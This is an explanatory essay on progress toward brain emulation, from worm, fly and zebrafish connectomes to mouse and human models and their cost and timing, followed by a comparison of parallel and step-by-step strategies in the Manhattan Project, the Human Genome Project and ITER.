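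A small example shows why they need both kinds of data. Suppose a connectome shows that neurons A and B each have ten synapses onto neuron C, but not how strongly those synapses act. Recordings show that A and B always fire together and that C's voltage then rises by 10 millivolts. A might contribute 9 and B 1, each might contribute 5, or A might raise the voltage by 15 while B lowers it by 5. Longer recordings won't distinguish these cases if A and B never fire separately. But if C's voltage still rises by 1 millivolt when a researcher silences A, she can tell that B contributes 1 and A contributes 9. Biologists can silence A with optogenetics, which uses light to switch chosen neurons on or off.

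The connectome also shows which of these experiments are worth doing. A fly's 140,000 neurons form nearly 20 billion ordered pairs, but only about 0.01% of those pairs are connected by a synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a proposal by Pospisil and others to concentrate on these roughly two million pairs. This would reduce the work about ten-thousandfold, if neurons without a direct connection have little direct effect on each other.

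Researchers can't wait for complete data before they start modelling, because nobody knows what complete data would include. When a model fails to predict new recordings, they have a reason to measure something else. They therefore have to repeat the cycle of recording, mapping and modelling, even though recording always comes before mapping within a single animal.

### Detail before size

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap followed a 2007 workshop at Oxford. According to Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, the contributors included Robin Hanson, who would soon tell Aaronson that he expected AI to come by this route. The roadmap goes from simple nervous systems to complex ones, starting with an animal like *C. elegans*, then other invertebrates, small mammals and finally people.

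Zanichelli and colleagues also start with small animals, but for a more specific reason. In their "detail-first" strategy, researchers would collect activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish larvae and flies. They could then build a model with all the details, remove one, and see whether the model's predictions got worse. If a fly model worked just as well without a certain type of receptor, there would be less reason to map that receptor in 70 million mouse neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues also want engineers to develop tools for mammals at the same time.

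This is de-risking in Steinhardt's sense, a cheap test before an expensive attempt. Schons estimates that a good emulation of a brain with under a million neurons would cost around $100 million, compared with about $1 billion for a mouse and tens of billions for a person. If projects are ranked by chance of failure per unit cost, the small brain should go before the mouse if it is more than a tenth as likely to fail, because it costs a tenth as much. Even if the mouse project were certain to fail, the small brain would need only a failure chance above 10%, which seems a safe assumption since nobody has successfully emulated even a worm.

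The rule also assumes that the mouse project would end if the small one failed, which is less certain. A fly project might fail because of something peculiar to flies, and a success might not carry over to mice. Many of the worm's neurons use smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes, and the worm relies heavily on chemical signals that travel outside its synapses. A detail that matters in a worm may matter much less in a mouse, and emulating a mammal may require something that we can't learn from any of the small animals.

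### The worm after 1986

John White and his colleagues took about 15 years to trace the worm's nervous system. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and couldn't handle the job, so they followed the neurons through printed photographs with coloured pens. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions (direct electrical connections) and 2,000 connections to muscles. Their diagram combined several worms.

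By the late 1990s researchers had planned comprehensive models of the worm but never built them. A Japanese team modelled its movements in 2005, using machine learning to estimate the many values nobody had measured. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a detailed virtual body and a model nervous system that can make it crawl. In the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the neurons send signals to the body but receive none from it.

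The wiring diagram left out most of the information these projects needed. Biologists have directly measured the electrical properties of only a few of the worm's neurons, so modellers borrow values from other species. The wiring also varies between worms, and 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ even between worms of the same sex and age.

Some of the worm's signals don't travel through the connections between its neurons. The worm makes over 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can drift from one neuron to others with no synapse between them. Francesco Randi and his colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time and watched how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the anatomy didn't predict. The plan to test only connected pairs in the fly could therefore miss some signals, although the worm may depend on neuropeptides more than other animals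 do.

Better recordings would help, but they are hard to get. Schons writes that the best ones capture about half the neurons in worms held still, and less than a third in worms that are free to move. Zanichelli and colleagues give a higher figure for moving worms, citing a study that measured about 150 neurons in the head, or half the worm's total. Each session in that study lasted 16 minutes, with fewer than two images a second.

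Recent models have made some progress. BAAIWorm, from 2024, simulates 136 neurons in detail and connects them to a body in simulated fluid, with sensory signals returning to the neurons. The simulated worm crawls towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. Its builders checked five neurons against electrical measurements and chose the parameters of the others by grouping similar neurons. They then adjusted the synapses until the whole network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. As in the example of A, B and C, other settings might have fitted the recordings just as well.

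Quilee Simeon and his colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modeling the biology. The networks could predict a worm's neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Based on how quickly the errors fell with more data, the researchers estimated that predicting nine times as far ahead would take about 30 times as much data, or some 8,400 worms. The result would still be a simulation rather than an emulation, because the networks don't reproduce the causes of the activity.

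The connectome was probably a prerequisite for emulating the worm, and biologists completed it early. Anyone who thought it was the last prerequisite would have expected an emulation in the late 1980s.

### Why the smallest brain isn't the easiest to record

The worm's main drawback is that it bends. Its head is about a twentieth of a millimetre wide and swings nearly twice that distance every second, while its body twists into waves, circles and loops, so software has to recognise each neuron again after every movement.

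A zebrafish larva has over 300 times as many neurons as the worm, but its brain is transparent and doesn't change shape as it swims. It also breathes through its skin for about the first two weeks, so researchers can set its head in a clear gel without anaesthetic and record most of the brain. The table shows where the research stood in autumn 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
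|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | about 300 | whole nervous system, in several animals | about half |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain photographed, proofreading under way | about 70,000 to 80,000, roughly once a second |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | whole brain | whole brain filmed, but not cell by cell |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, partly proofread | about 1 million |
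| Human | about 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, 104 cells proofread | about 100 with one probe |

The method that works in the fish is harder to use in the fly, although their brains are similar in size. The air-filled tubes that carry oxygen through the fly's brain scatter the light, and many of its neurons are only two or three thousandths of a millimetre across. In a mouse, researchers can use light to distinguish single cells only to a depth of about 1.5 millimetres. In people, they can't add the genes that make neurons glow, so they use electrodes, usually for a few minutes during brain surgery.

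Mapping methods transfer from small brains to large ones better than recording methods do. Researchers slice, photograph and trace a mouse's brain in much the same way as a fly's, and the main difference is the amount of work. Connectomes of large brains may therefore become available long before anyone can record the same brains cell by cell. Zanichelli and colleagues think complete recordings of a human brain may never be possible.

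For mammals, then, the plan depends on learning to infer what a neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules. How to do this looks like a prerequisite question for human emulation, and researchers could check the answer against nearly complete recordings only in small animals. A team from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google has begun this work in zebrafish. After hundreds of attempts, it recorded over 70,000 neurons in one larva and then scanned the same brain. According to Schons, the project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and the team expected to finish the connectome in 2026.

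### A fly that tastes sugar

In 2024, Philip Shiu and his colleagues published a model of the adult fly's brain with more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, taken from the new connectome. Each model neuron has a voltage that rises or falls with incoming signals and otherwise returns gradually to its resting level. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets.

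When one neuron fires, it changes the next neuron's voltage by *W* times the number of synapses between them, raising it if the firing neuron is excitatory and lowering it if the firing neuron is inhibitory. If one neuron has 20 excitatory synapses onto a target and another has 15 inhibitory ones, a spike from each raises the target's voltage by a net 5*W*. The researchers used a single value of *W* for the entire brain, chosen so that firing the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

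With only that number adjusted, the model reproduced the neural activity behind feeding and antennal grooming. The team compared 164 of its predictions with experiments on real flies, including some in which they silenced or activated particular neurons, and 91% were correct. Other researchers then used the model to help identify the circuits that make a walking fly stop.

The model is still a long way from a virtual fly. Its neurons stay quiet until a signal reaches them, while those in a living brain are always active. Schons describes most of the virtual brain as silenced so that it wouldn't interfere with feeding, which may refer to this assumption. The model also leaves out gap junctions and most of the slower effects of brain chemicals, and it can't learn, fly, sing or court a mate. The team adjusted *W* on the feeding circuit, which biologists already knew well, so predicting feeding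 was an easier test than predicting an unfamiliar behaviour. The 2025 report, which Shiu wrote with four others, describes the results as encouraging.

Even so, the fly model succeeded without a faithful model of the worm, which was supposed to come first. Fly biologists can switch individual cell types on and off and can usually tell which neurons are excitatory, so they had good ways to build and test such a model. Emulating the worm may turn out to be a step that researchers can skip.

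Another model suggests how researchers might manage without complete recordings. Janne Lappalainen and his colleagues took the wiring of part of the fly's visual system and trained the unknown values until the network could detect motion in film clips. Many of its neurons then behaved like those in real flies, although the team hadn't trained it on neural recordings. The results got much worse when they removed the correct wiring or mixed up excitation and inhibition. This is the sort of evidence the detail-first strategy is meant to produce. But this method depends on knowing what a circuit is for, which is much easier with motion detection than with most of the brain.

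Lifelike movement is weaker evidence of brain emulation than it looks. Roman Vaxenburg and his colleagues built a virtual fly that walks, makes sharp turns in the air and follows winding trenches, but an ordinary artificial neural network controls it. A video of a digital fly therefore doesn't show what controls its legs. A connectome might control them, or it might only choose between movements that another program has already learned. Zanichelli and colleagues note that nobody had yet run a model of the fly's whole brain with every neuron active at its normal resting level.

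### The price of a wiring map

The worm's connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, or roughly $5 million altogether. Recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Most of the saving came from software that traces neurons automatically. In 2018, people needed an average of 11 hours to trace one fly neuron, and by 2021 they needed about 19 minutes to correct one that software had traced.

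At $100 per neuron, a mouse connectome would still cost $7 billion and a human one $8.6 trillion. Mouse neurons are also larger and have more branches. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron for rodents, and calculates that a billion-dollar budget would cover a connectome at about $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a person.

Schons also reports a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, for mapping a whole mouse brain. Photographing it would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could last 17 years. When Schons read this, he thought brain emulation was absurd. He now thinks recent advances offer a way to map the mouse brain in about five years for $100 million.

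Two of these advances avoid the old method instead of speeding it up. Expansion microscopy soaks brain tissue in a material like the one in nappies and expands it up to twenty times in each direction, so that synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. E11 Bio, a nonprofit, makes neurons easier to tell apart by giving them different combinations of proteins that show up as colours. The third is PATHFINDER, a program from Google Research that traces neurons and rejects implausible shapes, reducing human proofreading about 80-fold.

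We can roughly check the new price against the old one. An 80-fold reduction would cut Wellcome's proofreading cost to $90–260 million. Adding its original cost for photography would bring the total to about $290–560 million. This agrees quite well with Schons's estimate, elsewhere in his essay, that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions. To reach $100 million, photography would also have to become much cheaper, and proofreading would have to cost almost nothing.

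The five years seem more believable for imaging. One expansion method took 6.5 hours to image about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. At that speed, a single microscope would need about 330 years to image a whole brain of 450 cubic millimetres, so 67 microscopes could finish in five. But nobody has tried to prepare and align so much expanded tissue. E11 Bio's demonstration covered about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, and a mouse brain is about 45,000 times larger. The estimate is a reason to try a larger piece next, but it does not yet establish what a whole brain would require.

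Cheaper connectomes are useful even if nobody ever emulates a mouse. Biologists already use the fly's connectome to find which neurons send signals to the one they are studying. Mapping is therefore more useful on its own than many parts of an emulation project, and a laboratory can justify it without predicting when emulation will be achieved.

### Starting near the top

Some researchers didn't wait for work on the small animals to succeed. The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005, long before anyone had a connectome of even a small piece of mammalian brain. His team modelled the rat's cortex, the outer layer of the brain. They placed computer models of 60 types of neuron at realistic densities, connected neurons whose branches passed close to each other, and then removed connections until the totals matched measurements.

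The project's largest recent model has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses, and its activity resembles that of real tissue in several experiments. But its wiring is only statistically realistic, and the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac has criticised the method as a kind of bootstrapping. Many different settings could produce similar activity, and some of the tests used data from parts of the cortex that the model wasn't meant to represent.

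Markram said in 2009 that a detailed model of a human brain could be ready within ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose his Human Brain Project as a flagship programme, with a planned budget of about a billion euros over a decade. The following year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter complaining that its aims were too narrow and that it was poorly managed, and the programme later changed its leadership and priorities. By the time it ended in 2023, it had produced new brain atlases and computing tools but had not emulated a human brain.

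A mammalian model can still be useful before models of smaller animals are finished. Researchers at the Allen Institute in Seattle built a model of a column of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, using recordings from the same area. Independent experiments confirmed some of its predictions about the wiring. The column was also small and well measured enough for the researchers to find the model's mistakes. When a later study found that the model got certain electrical signals wrong, they could correct its connections.

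In 2024, Wenlian Lu and his colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai went straight to the full human number of neurons, reporting a model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses that ran on about 14,000 graphics chips. At its slowest, it ran at about 1/120 the speed of a real brain, taking ten hours to simulate five minutes.

The wiring came from brain scans made up of cubes three millimetres wide, each containing nearly two million neurons on average. The scans gave estimates of how strongly the cubes were connected, and the programmers used those estimates as probabilities for linking individual neurons. They also gave each neuron fewer than 600 synapses on average, which Schons considers five to ten times too few. They adjusted the model to make its activity match scans of a person looking at pictures, and achieved a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. That correlation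 compares averages over millions of neurons, so it can't show that the neurons are connected correctly.

This hardly begins to emulate a person, but it did show that a machine can hold a network of this size, and that the chips spend most of their time waiting for messages from each other. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest model neurons would take about 20,000 modern graphics chips, while a mouse brain would take about 20. Computing is expensive, but it no longer looks like the part most likely to stop the project. The people who started with the human brain settled a question that simulating a worm could not have settled, because even a computer from the 1980s could run 300 simple neurons.

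### When a human emulation might arrive

In 2008 Hanson expected emulation within about half a century, or by the late 2050s. Schons, writing with 18 more years of evidence, thinks his readers will probably live to see a human brain running on a computer. He expects an accurate emulation of a fly or fish larva within three to eight years, a convincing emulation of a mouse in the 2030s, and one of a human by the late 2040s.

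He calls the last two dates optimistic, and both depend on the small-brain emulation working first. He would add up to ten years to the mouse estimate and 20 to 50 to the human one, which extends the latter almost to 2100. His cost estimates could also be ten times too low. The phrase "the next few decades" conveys little of this range.

A forecast like this can easily set too early a date, because emulation isn't possible until the last capability it needs is ready. Suppose recording, mapping and modelling each have a 50% chance of being good enough by 2048. If their progress is independent, the chance that all three are ready is 12.5%. Each would need a chance of about 79% for the whole project to have a 50% chance. Progress isn't independent, since more money or better software would help all three, so the combined chance would be between 12.5% and 50%. A new way to infer activity from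 structure would raise that chance by making one requirement much easier to meet.

Hanson's date for emulation may still be about right, but his expectation that AI would come from it now looks doubtful. Scott Alexander gives an even chance that AI will be able to do most knowledge work by 2034, well over a decade before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. Emulation would come first only if AI progress slowed a great deal or brain researchers had far more money and luck. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

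Advanced AI would in turn make emulation easier, as programs that trace neurons already do. Schons doubts that this would shorten the whole project as much as people might hope, because much of it is slow physical work on tissue. If a 20-year project includes ten years of laboratory work that can't go any faster, and AI does everything else ten times as quickly, the project still takes 11 years. A careful team would also want to succeed with a mouse before scanning a person. Mapping destroys the brain, so the team can't go back if it later discovers that it should have measured another molecule.

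Schons expects researchers to build the first human emulation by combining data from many brains, so it probably won't represent any particular person. He regards copying one person's memories and character as a further and more speculative step. A generic emulation could still be useful for studying mental illness or testing treatments.

How much the date matters depends on what people want the emulation for. Schons first became interested in emulation because he hoped that AI built from human brains might share human values, and he has become less certain of this as AI has advanced. An emulation that arrives in 2060 may be too late for that purpose, but a psychiatrist could still use it to test a drug.

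## Steps in order or at the same time: the atomic bomb, the human genome and fusion power

Brain researchers have to decide whether to finish their work on the worm and the fly before they start on the mouse. Governments have faced similar choices with much more money at stake. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began most of its steps before it had finished the earlier ones. The Human Genome Project, which read the three billion chemical letters of human DNA, mostly took its steps in order. Fusion researchers planned a series of machines, and the next one, a giant reactor in the south of France called ITER, is many years late.

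| Programme | Planned order | Planned date | Actual or current date | Planned cost | Actual or current cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | everything at once | good chance by mid-1945 | first test in July 1945 | about $400 million | $1.9 billion by the end of 1945 |
| Human genome | maps and simpler organisms, then the full sequence | 2005 | 2003, with the last large gaps closed in 2022 | about $3 billion | about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars |
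| ITER | ITER, then a demonstration power plant | first operation in 2016 | research from 2034, full fuel from 2039 | about €5 billion | over $22 billion by one estimate |

### Building before knowing

An atomic bomb needs a material whose atoms split when neutrons hit them and release more neutrons, which split more atoms in a chain reaction. In 1942 physicists had two candidates. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest, because the rest behaves the same way chemically and is only about 1% heavier. Plutonium is easier to separate, but engineers would have to make it in nuclear reactors, and chemists had seen only microscopic amounts.

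Nobody knew how much of either material a bomb would need. That October, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, asked scientists in Chicago how accurate their estimate was, and they said it was right to within a factor of ten. If they estimated 100 pounds, the true figure might be anywhere from 10 to 1,000. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes Groves comparing himself to a caterer who must be ready for anywhere from ten to a thousand guests.

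Groves took four steps at the same time instead of one after another: settling the quantity of material needed, comparing methods in a laboratory, testing in a small plant and building a large one. In December 1942, the *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (National Security Archive, 1942) scheduled a ten-stage gaseous diffusion plant for completion by the middle of 1943. Gaseous diffusion pumps uranium gas through fine barriers, which the lighter atoms pass slightly more easily. The committee in charge expected this small plant to help a great deal with the design of the full one, which would have 4,600 units, but it didn't intend to wait for the small plant before going ahead with the full one.

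It also wanted reactors to make plutonium, and a small plant for the electromagnetic method, which uses magnets to bend beams of uranium atoms so that the lighter ones curve more sharply. In June the committee had hoped to cut four methods to one or two within six months. By December it had cut them to three and thought it unsafe to drop any more.

This caution was reasonable, because the experts kept changing their minds. Scherer (2011) notes in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* that the methods' rankings changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was one of the two favourites in December 1941, but the project cancelled its production plant eleven months later. Reviewers also doubted that the electromagnetic method could ever make enough uranium to matter, according to the Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb*. James Conant, one of the project's scientific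 leaders, disagreed, and they compromised on a plant of intermediate size. The electromagnetic method later did the final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb.

The committee estimated its chances of success by several dates, in words rather than numbers. It saw an extremely small chance of producing bombs at the desired rate before June 1944, a somewhat better chance before January 1945, and a good chance by the middle of 1945. It put the cost at about $400 million but admitted that too much was unknown for even an approximate estimate.

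The estimated dates proved much more accurate than the estimated cost. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives a total of $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, nearly five times the estimate. The diffusion plant cost $512 million instead of $150 million, and the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, cost $390 million instead of $100 million. The electromagnetic plant cost $478 million, though the original estimate of $10 million was for a much smaller plant. The laboratory at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, accounted for only 4% of the total. Most of the money went into factories, many of which would have been useless if their method had failed.

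### The crisis of 1944

By the spring of 1944, none of the methods for enriching uranium was working well enough, and plutonium had turned out to be unsuitable for the bomb that Los Alamos was designing.

That design was a gun that fired one piece of material into another to start the chain reaction. Los Alamos concentrated on the plutonium version, because a success there could be adapted for uranium with small changes. As a backup, a small group worked on implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it from all sides.

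In April the laboratory received its first plutonium from a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The plutonium's atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in an earlier sample, which had come from a particle accelerator. Plutonium that stays in a reactor can absorb an extra neutron and become plutonium-240, which is much less stable. In a gun, neutrons from these spontaneous splits would start the reaction too early, and the two pieces would melt before they came together. On 17 July the project's leaders gave up the plutonium gun.

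Hanford's first reactor was then about two months from starting up, and the project had no workable design for a bomb that could use the plutonium it would make. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, reorganised the laboratory within two weeks to work on implosion. This method required squeezing the plutonium almost perfectly evenly, which nobody had achieved, and the Department of Energy describes an implosion weapon at that point as "a long shot".

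To help solve the uranium problem, Oppenheimer had suggested in June adding thermal diffusion, a method the project had earlier passed over, to enrich the uranium slightly before the other plants processed it. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build the plant, which cost less than 1% of the project's total. By the spring of 1945 uranium was going through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then the electromagnetic plant. The project could use these alternative methods in sequence because each plant could take in uranium that another had partly enriched. Lenfle points out that earlier writers on parallel research had assumed that managers must eventually choose one route and drop the rest.

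In August 1944 Groves promised a uranium gun bomb by 1 August 1945, and implosion bombs in the second quarter of 1945 if the experiments went well. The army tested an implosion bomb on 16 July 1945, dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and dropped a second implosion bomb on Nagasaki three days later. According to a wartime letter in the National Security Archive, the plan was to have enough material for six bombs in the first half of 1945, but Brookings lists four bombs in all, one of them unused.

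How to make plutonium explode was a prerequisite question for the plutonium bomb, and it still had to be answered even though Hanford was being built at the same time. The overlap meant that the plutonium was ready soon after the answer. If Groves had waited to test reactor-made plutonium before starting on Hanford, construction would have begun about a year later. He might also have cancelled it, since the evidence in April 1944 looked bad.

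Besides its expense, a programme that does everything at once has few natural points at which to stop and reconsider. In 1942 the committee feared that Germany might be six months or a year ahead, but Germany was far behind and surrendered two months before the first test. The bombs killed more than 100,000 people in Japan, a country the committee hadn't considered a serious competitor. Aaronson's warning that people may discover on the way that they had the wrong goal applied even to a project that lasted three years.

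### Nelson's argument for parallel attempts

The economist Richard Nelson used the atomic bomb as an example when he studied how the US Air Force should develop new weapons. In a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and then in a 1961 paper, he asked when it is worth trying several approaches to the same result at once.

Suppose a task has three independent routes, each with a 40% chance of working. All three fail with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so trying them all at once gives a 78% chance that at least one works, at three times the cost of trying one. Someone who tries them in turn, stopping at the first success, has the same 78% chance but makes only 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 = 1.96 attempts on average. If each attempt takes a year, trying all three at once therefore uses about one more attempt and saves about one year on average.

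Nelson's own example was a fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and finish the best. Scherer, who worked on the same problem, added the option of building them one at a time and stopping at the first good design. The last column adds Nelson's cost of delay, $1 million for each month.

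| Plan | Average cost | Average time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to three in turn | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

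Building two prototypes at the same time costs less overall than building one, even if delay costs nothing. The second prototype costs $10 million, but it raises the chance of finding a good design from 40% to 64%, which saves an average of $12 million in later work. Building prototypes one after another costs even less but takes longer. Building three at the same time is better than building three one after another only if a month's delay costs more than about $540,000.

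The result depends heavily on cheap prototypes. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommended parallel work most clearly when the planned advance is large, nobody knows which route is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the whole system. The Manhattan Project met the first two conditions but not the third, because it carried several routes through to full-sized factories. Its leaders had no time to wait for prototypes, so they paid far more than the Air Force in Nelson's analysis would have for the same protection against choosing the wrong route.

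The independence of the routes matters just as much. Suppose all three depend on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, and each then has an 80% chance of working. Each route alone still has a 40% chance, but the chance that at least one works is just under 50%, instead of the 78% it would be if the routes were independent. The uranium plants shared an assumption in this way, since all of them would have been useless if uranium-235 had failed to explode. Physicists in 1942 thought such a failure very unlikely, but they couldn't rule it out without producing a substantial amount of uranium-235.

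Planners can also mix the two approaches. In one of Scherer's calculations, each project has a 5% chance of success and the planner wants a 95% chance overall within six periods. The cheapest schedule starts six projects in the first period and gradually increases the number to 17 in the last. If an early project succeeds, the planner avoids paying for the largest batches. Scherer also found that the case for running projects one after another is stronger when each finished project teaches people how to do the next one better.

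### The genome in order

Biologists planning to read, or sequence, the human genome had reason to expect to learn a lot of that sort. In 1988 the longest continuous stretch of DNA that anyone had sequenced was between 100,000 and 200,000 letters, and the human genome has about three billion. The National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988) advised the US government to spend $200 million a year for 15 years, but to put off large-scale sequencing until the technology improved.

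Its committee wanted mapping to start immediately. A genetic linkage map shows roughly where genes lie, based on how often families inherit two traits together. A physical map puts pieces of DNA in order along each chromosome. With such a map, biologists can cut the genome into manageable pieces, read each one and know where it belongs.

The maps were also quite valuable on their own. Laboratories looking for the genes behind diseases such as cystic fibrosis were each searching the whole genome for one gene at a time. The committee thought that a shared collection of ordered DNA pieces would quickly justify its cost by sparing them this work, even if nobody ever read the full sequence.

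Meanwhile, pilot projects would each try to read about a million letters in a row. The committee wanted to learn from them where larger projects would run into trouble, and in particular whether repeated stretches of DNA would make the pieces hard to put together. It recommended against building large sequencing centres yet, and wanted each project to aim for a five- to tenfold improvement in speed or scale. The human genome is 3,000 times as long as a pilot stretch, so reaching that length would take about five successive fivefold improvements.

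The committee wanted the genomes of bacteria, yeast, worms and flies mainly to help interpret the human sequence, though reading them also gave biologists practice. In the plan for brain emulation, by contrast, success with a worm is supposed to show people how to emulate a mouse. If a human gene resembles a yeast gene, researchers can study what it does in yeast. They didn't need the yeast genome to read the human one, so it was only a stepping stone to that goal. It was closer to a prerequisite for understanding what the human sequence does, and the committee wanted the work on simpler organisms to go on in parallel with the work on humans.

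Better technology allowed the Department of Energy (1990) to set more specific goals in the project's first five-year plan than the advisers had set in 1988. The project began in 1990 and was due to finish in 2005. Researchers finished a detailed genetic map in 1994, the yeast genome in 1996 and the worm's in 1998. They announced the human sequence in April 2003, two years early, at a cost of about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars.

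Waiting for better technology saved a lot of money. At a dollar a letter, one pass through the genome would have used up the $3 billion that the National Research Council had proposed. By late 2002 the project was paying less than nine cents a letter, or about $270 million for the same number of letters. Waiting also helped bring the date forward, as did competition, which the project faced from 1998.

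### Celera tries to skip the map

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, soon named Celera, would sequence the human genome in three years for about $300 million. Celera planned to save time by skipping the physical map. It would break the whole genome into small pieces, read the ends of millions of them and use a computer to fit them together by their overlaps.

The danger was the repeats the National Research Council had asked about. Assembling the genome was like rebuilding a long song from several shredded copies. If the chorus is longer than any scrap, no scrap shows which verse follows which. The public project's map was like separating the pages before shredding them, so a chorus could be confused only with others on the same page. Celera read both ends of pieces of roughly known length, up to about 50,000 letters. If one end lay in the verse before a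 chorus and the other in the verse after it, the computer could connect the two verses.

Celera tested the method on the fruit fly, whose genome is much smaller, and published a good draft in March 2000. This was a sensible way to reduce the risk, though the human genome contains far more repeats. In response to Celera, the public project had brought its target date forward to 2003 and decided to produce a rough draft first. The two projects announced their drafts together in June 2000 and published them in February 2001.

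Scientists then disagreed about whether Celera had done without the map. The company had cut the public project's freely available sequences into artificial fragments and combined them with its own data. In 2002 three leaders of the public project, Robert Waterston, Eric Lander and John Sulston, argued that the fragments overlapped so regularly that they preserved most of the public project's assembly. Celera's scientists replied that their program hadn't used that information in the way the critics claimed.

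A fairer test came in 2004, when Celera's scientists published a version made only from the company's own data. It covered most of the genome and put most of it in the right order, so the physical map wasn't a prerequisite for a useful sequence. But another study that year found that Celera's method had lost or merged many long, nearly identical repeated stretches. The map was most useful in parts of the genome like these, which were hard to assemble.

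Even with the map, the public project could not assemble the most repetitive parts of the genome. Its 2003 sequence left out about 8%, mostly around the middle of chromosomes and in other highly repetitive regions. The Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium filled these gaps in 2022, in a genome that lacked a Y chromosome, and finished the Y in 2023. It used new machines that read tens of thousands of letters or more at a time, so a single fragment could contain a whole repeat. The public project had been right to stop without this part, since the tools for it were almost 20 years away and the other 92% was already useful.

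### ITER and the plant that comes after it

In fusion, the process that powers the sun, light atomic nuclei join and release energy. The usual plan for a power plant is to heat deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, to over 100 million degrees. This turns them into a plasma, a gas of charged particles, which is held in a ring-shaped magnetic field. Smaller machines have produced fusion this way for decades, but they have always needed more heat than the fusion released.

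ITER is the step between those machines and a demonstration plant that would supply electricity. According to ITER's *Press conference*, its goal is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. At that level the plasma's own fusion would provide most of its heat, and nobody has run a large reactor in that state. A demonstration plant would also have to make its own tritium and run for long periods.

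When the partners signed the ITER agreement in 2006, they expected to produce the first plasma ten years later, in 2016. They later moved this date to 2019 and then to 2025. The 2024 schedule replaces the first-plasma milestone with a start of research in 2034, again ten years away.

That comparison is a little unfair, because the machine would do more in 2034. ITER (2024) describes the old first plasma as a brief test with little scientific value, while the new plan starts with a more complete reactor and 27 months of research. Full magnetic energy is now planned for 2036, three years later than in the 2016 schedule, and operation with deuterium and tritium for 2039, four years later. The delay is therefore nine years if measured to the start of operation, or four if measured to the use of deuterium and tritium. Anyone designing a demonstration plant cares mainly about 2039, when ITER begins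 to use the fuel that a plant would burn.

The cost is harder to state because members contribute many of the parts instead of paying for them through ITER, so no single set of accounts covers everything. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that the new plan adds €5 billion, and that ITER was still discussing costs with its members. Gizmodo, citing Scientific American, put the total at over $22 billion, four times the initial estimates.

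When steps must happen in order, a delay at one step delays every step that depends on it. Under Europe's 2012 fusion roadmap, a demonstration plant was to start running in the early 2040s. ITER was then due to start using deuterium and tritium as fuel in 2027. If designers need five years of results from ITER and then ten years to build, a 2027 start would let their plant run in 2042, while a 2039 start would push that to 2054. By 2018, the European roadmap had already moved the plant to around the middle of the century.

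Designers can reduce this by doing some of the work early, which can benefit both ITER and later plants. ITER now plans to line its reactor with tungsten instead of beryllium because later plants are likely to use tungsten. The British government has gone further and is planning a prototype plant for 2040, which leaves almost no time to learn from ITER's main experiments.

### Companies that didn't wait

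More than 50 private companies are also working on fusion, and few have made their plans depend on ITER. One of the best funded, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, uses the same kind of ring-shaped machine as ITER but with stronger magnets. If other conditions are equal, the fusion power from each cubic metre of plasma rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field. The company's first reactor, SPARC, has a field about 2.3 times as strong as ITER's, which gives about 28 times the power per cubic metre. SPARC can therefore be far smaller than ITER and is still designed to produce more fusion power than the heating it receives.

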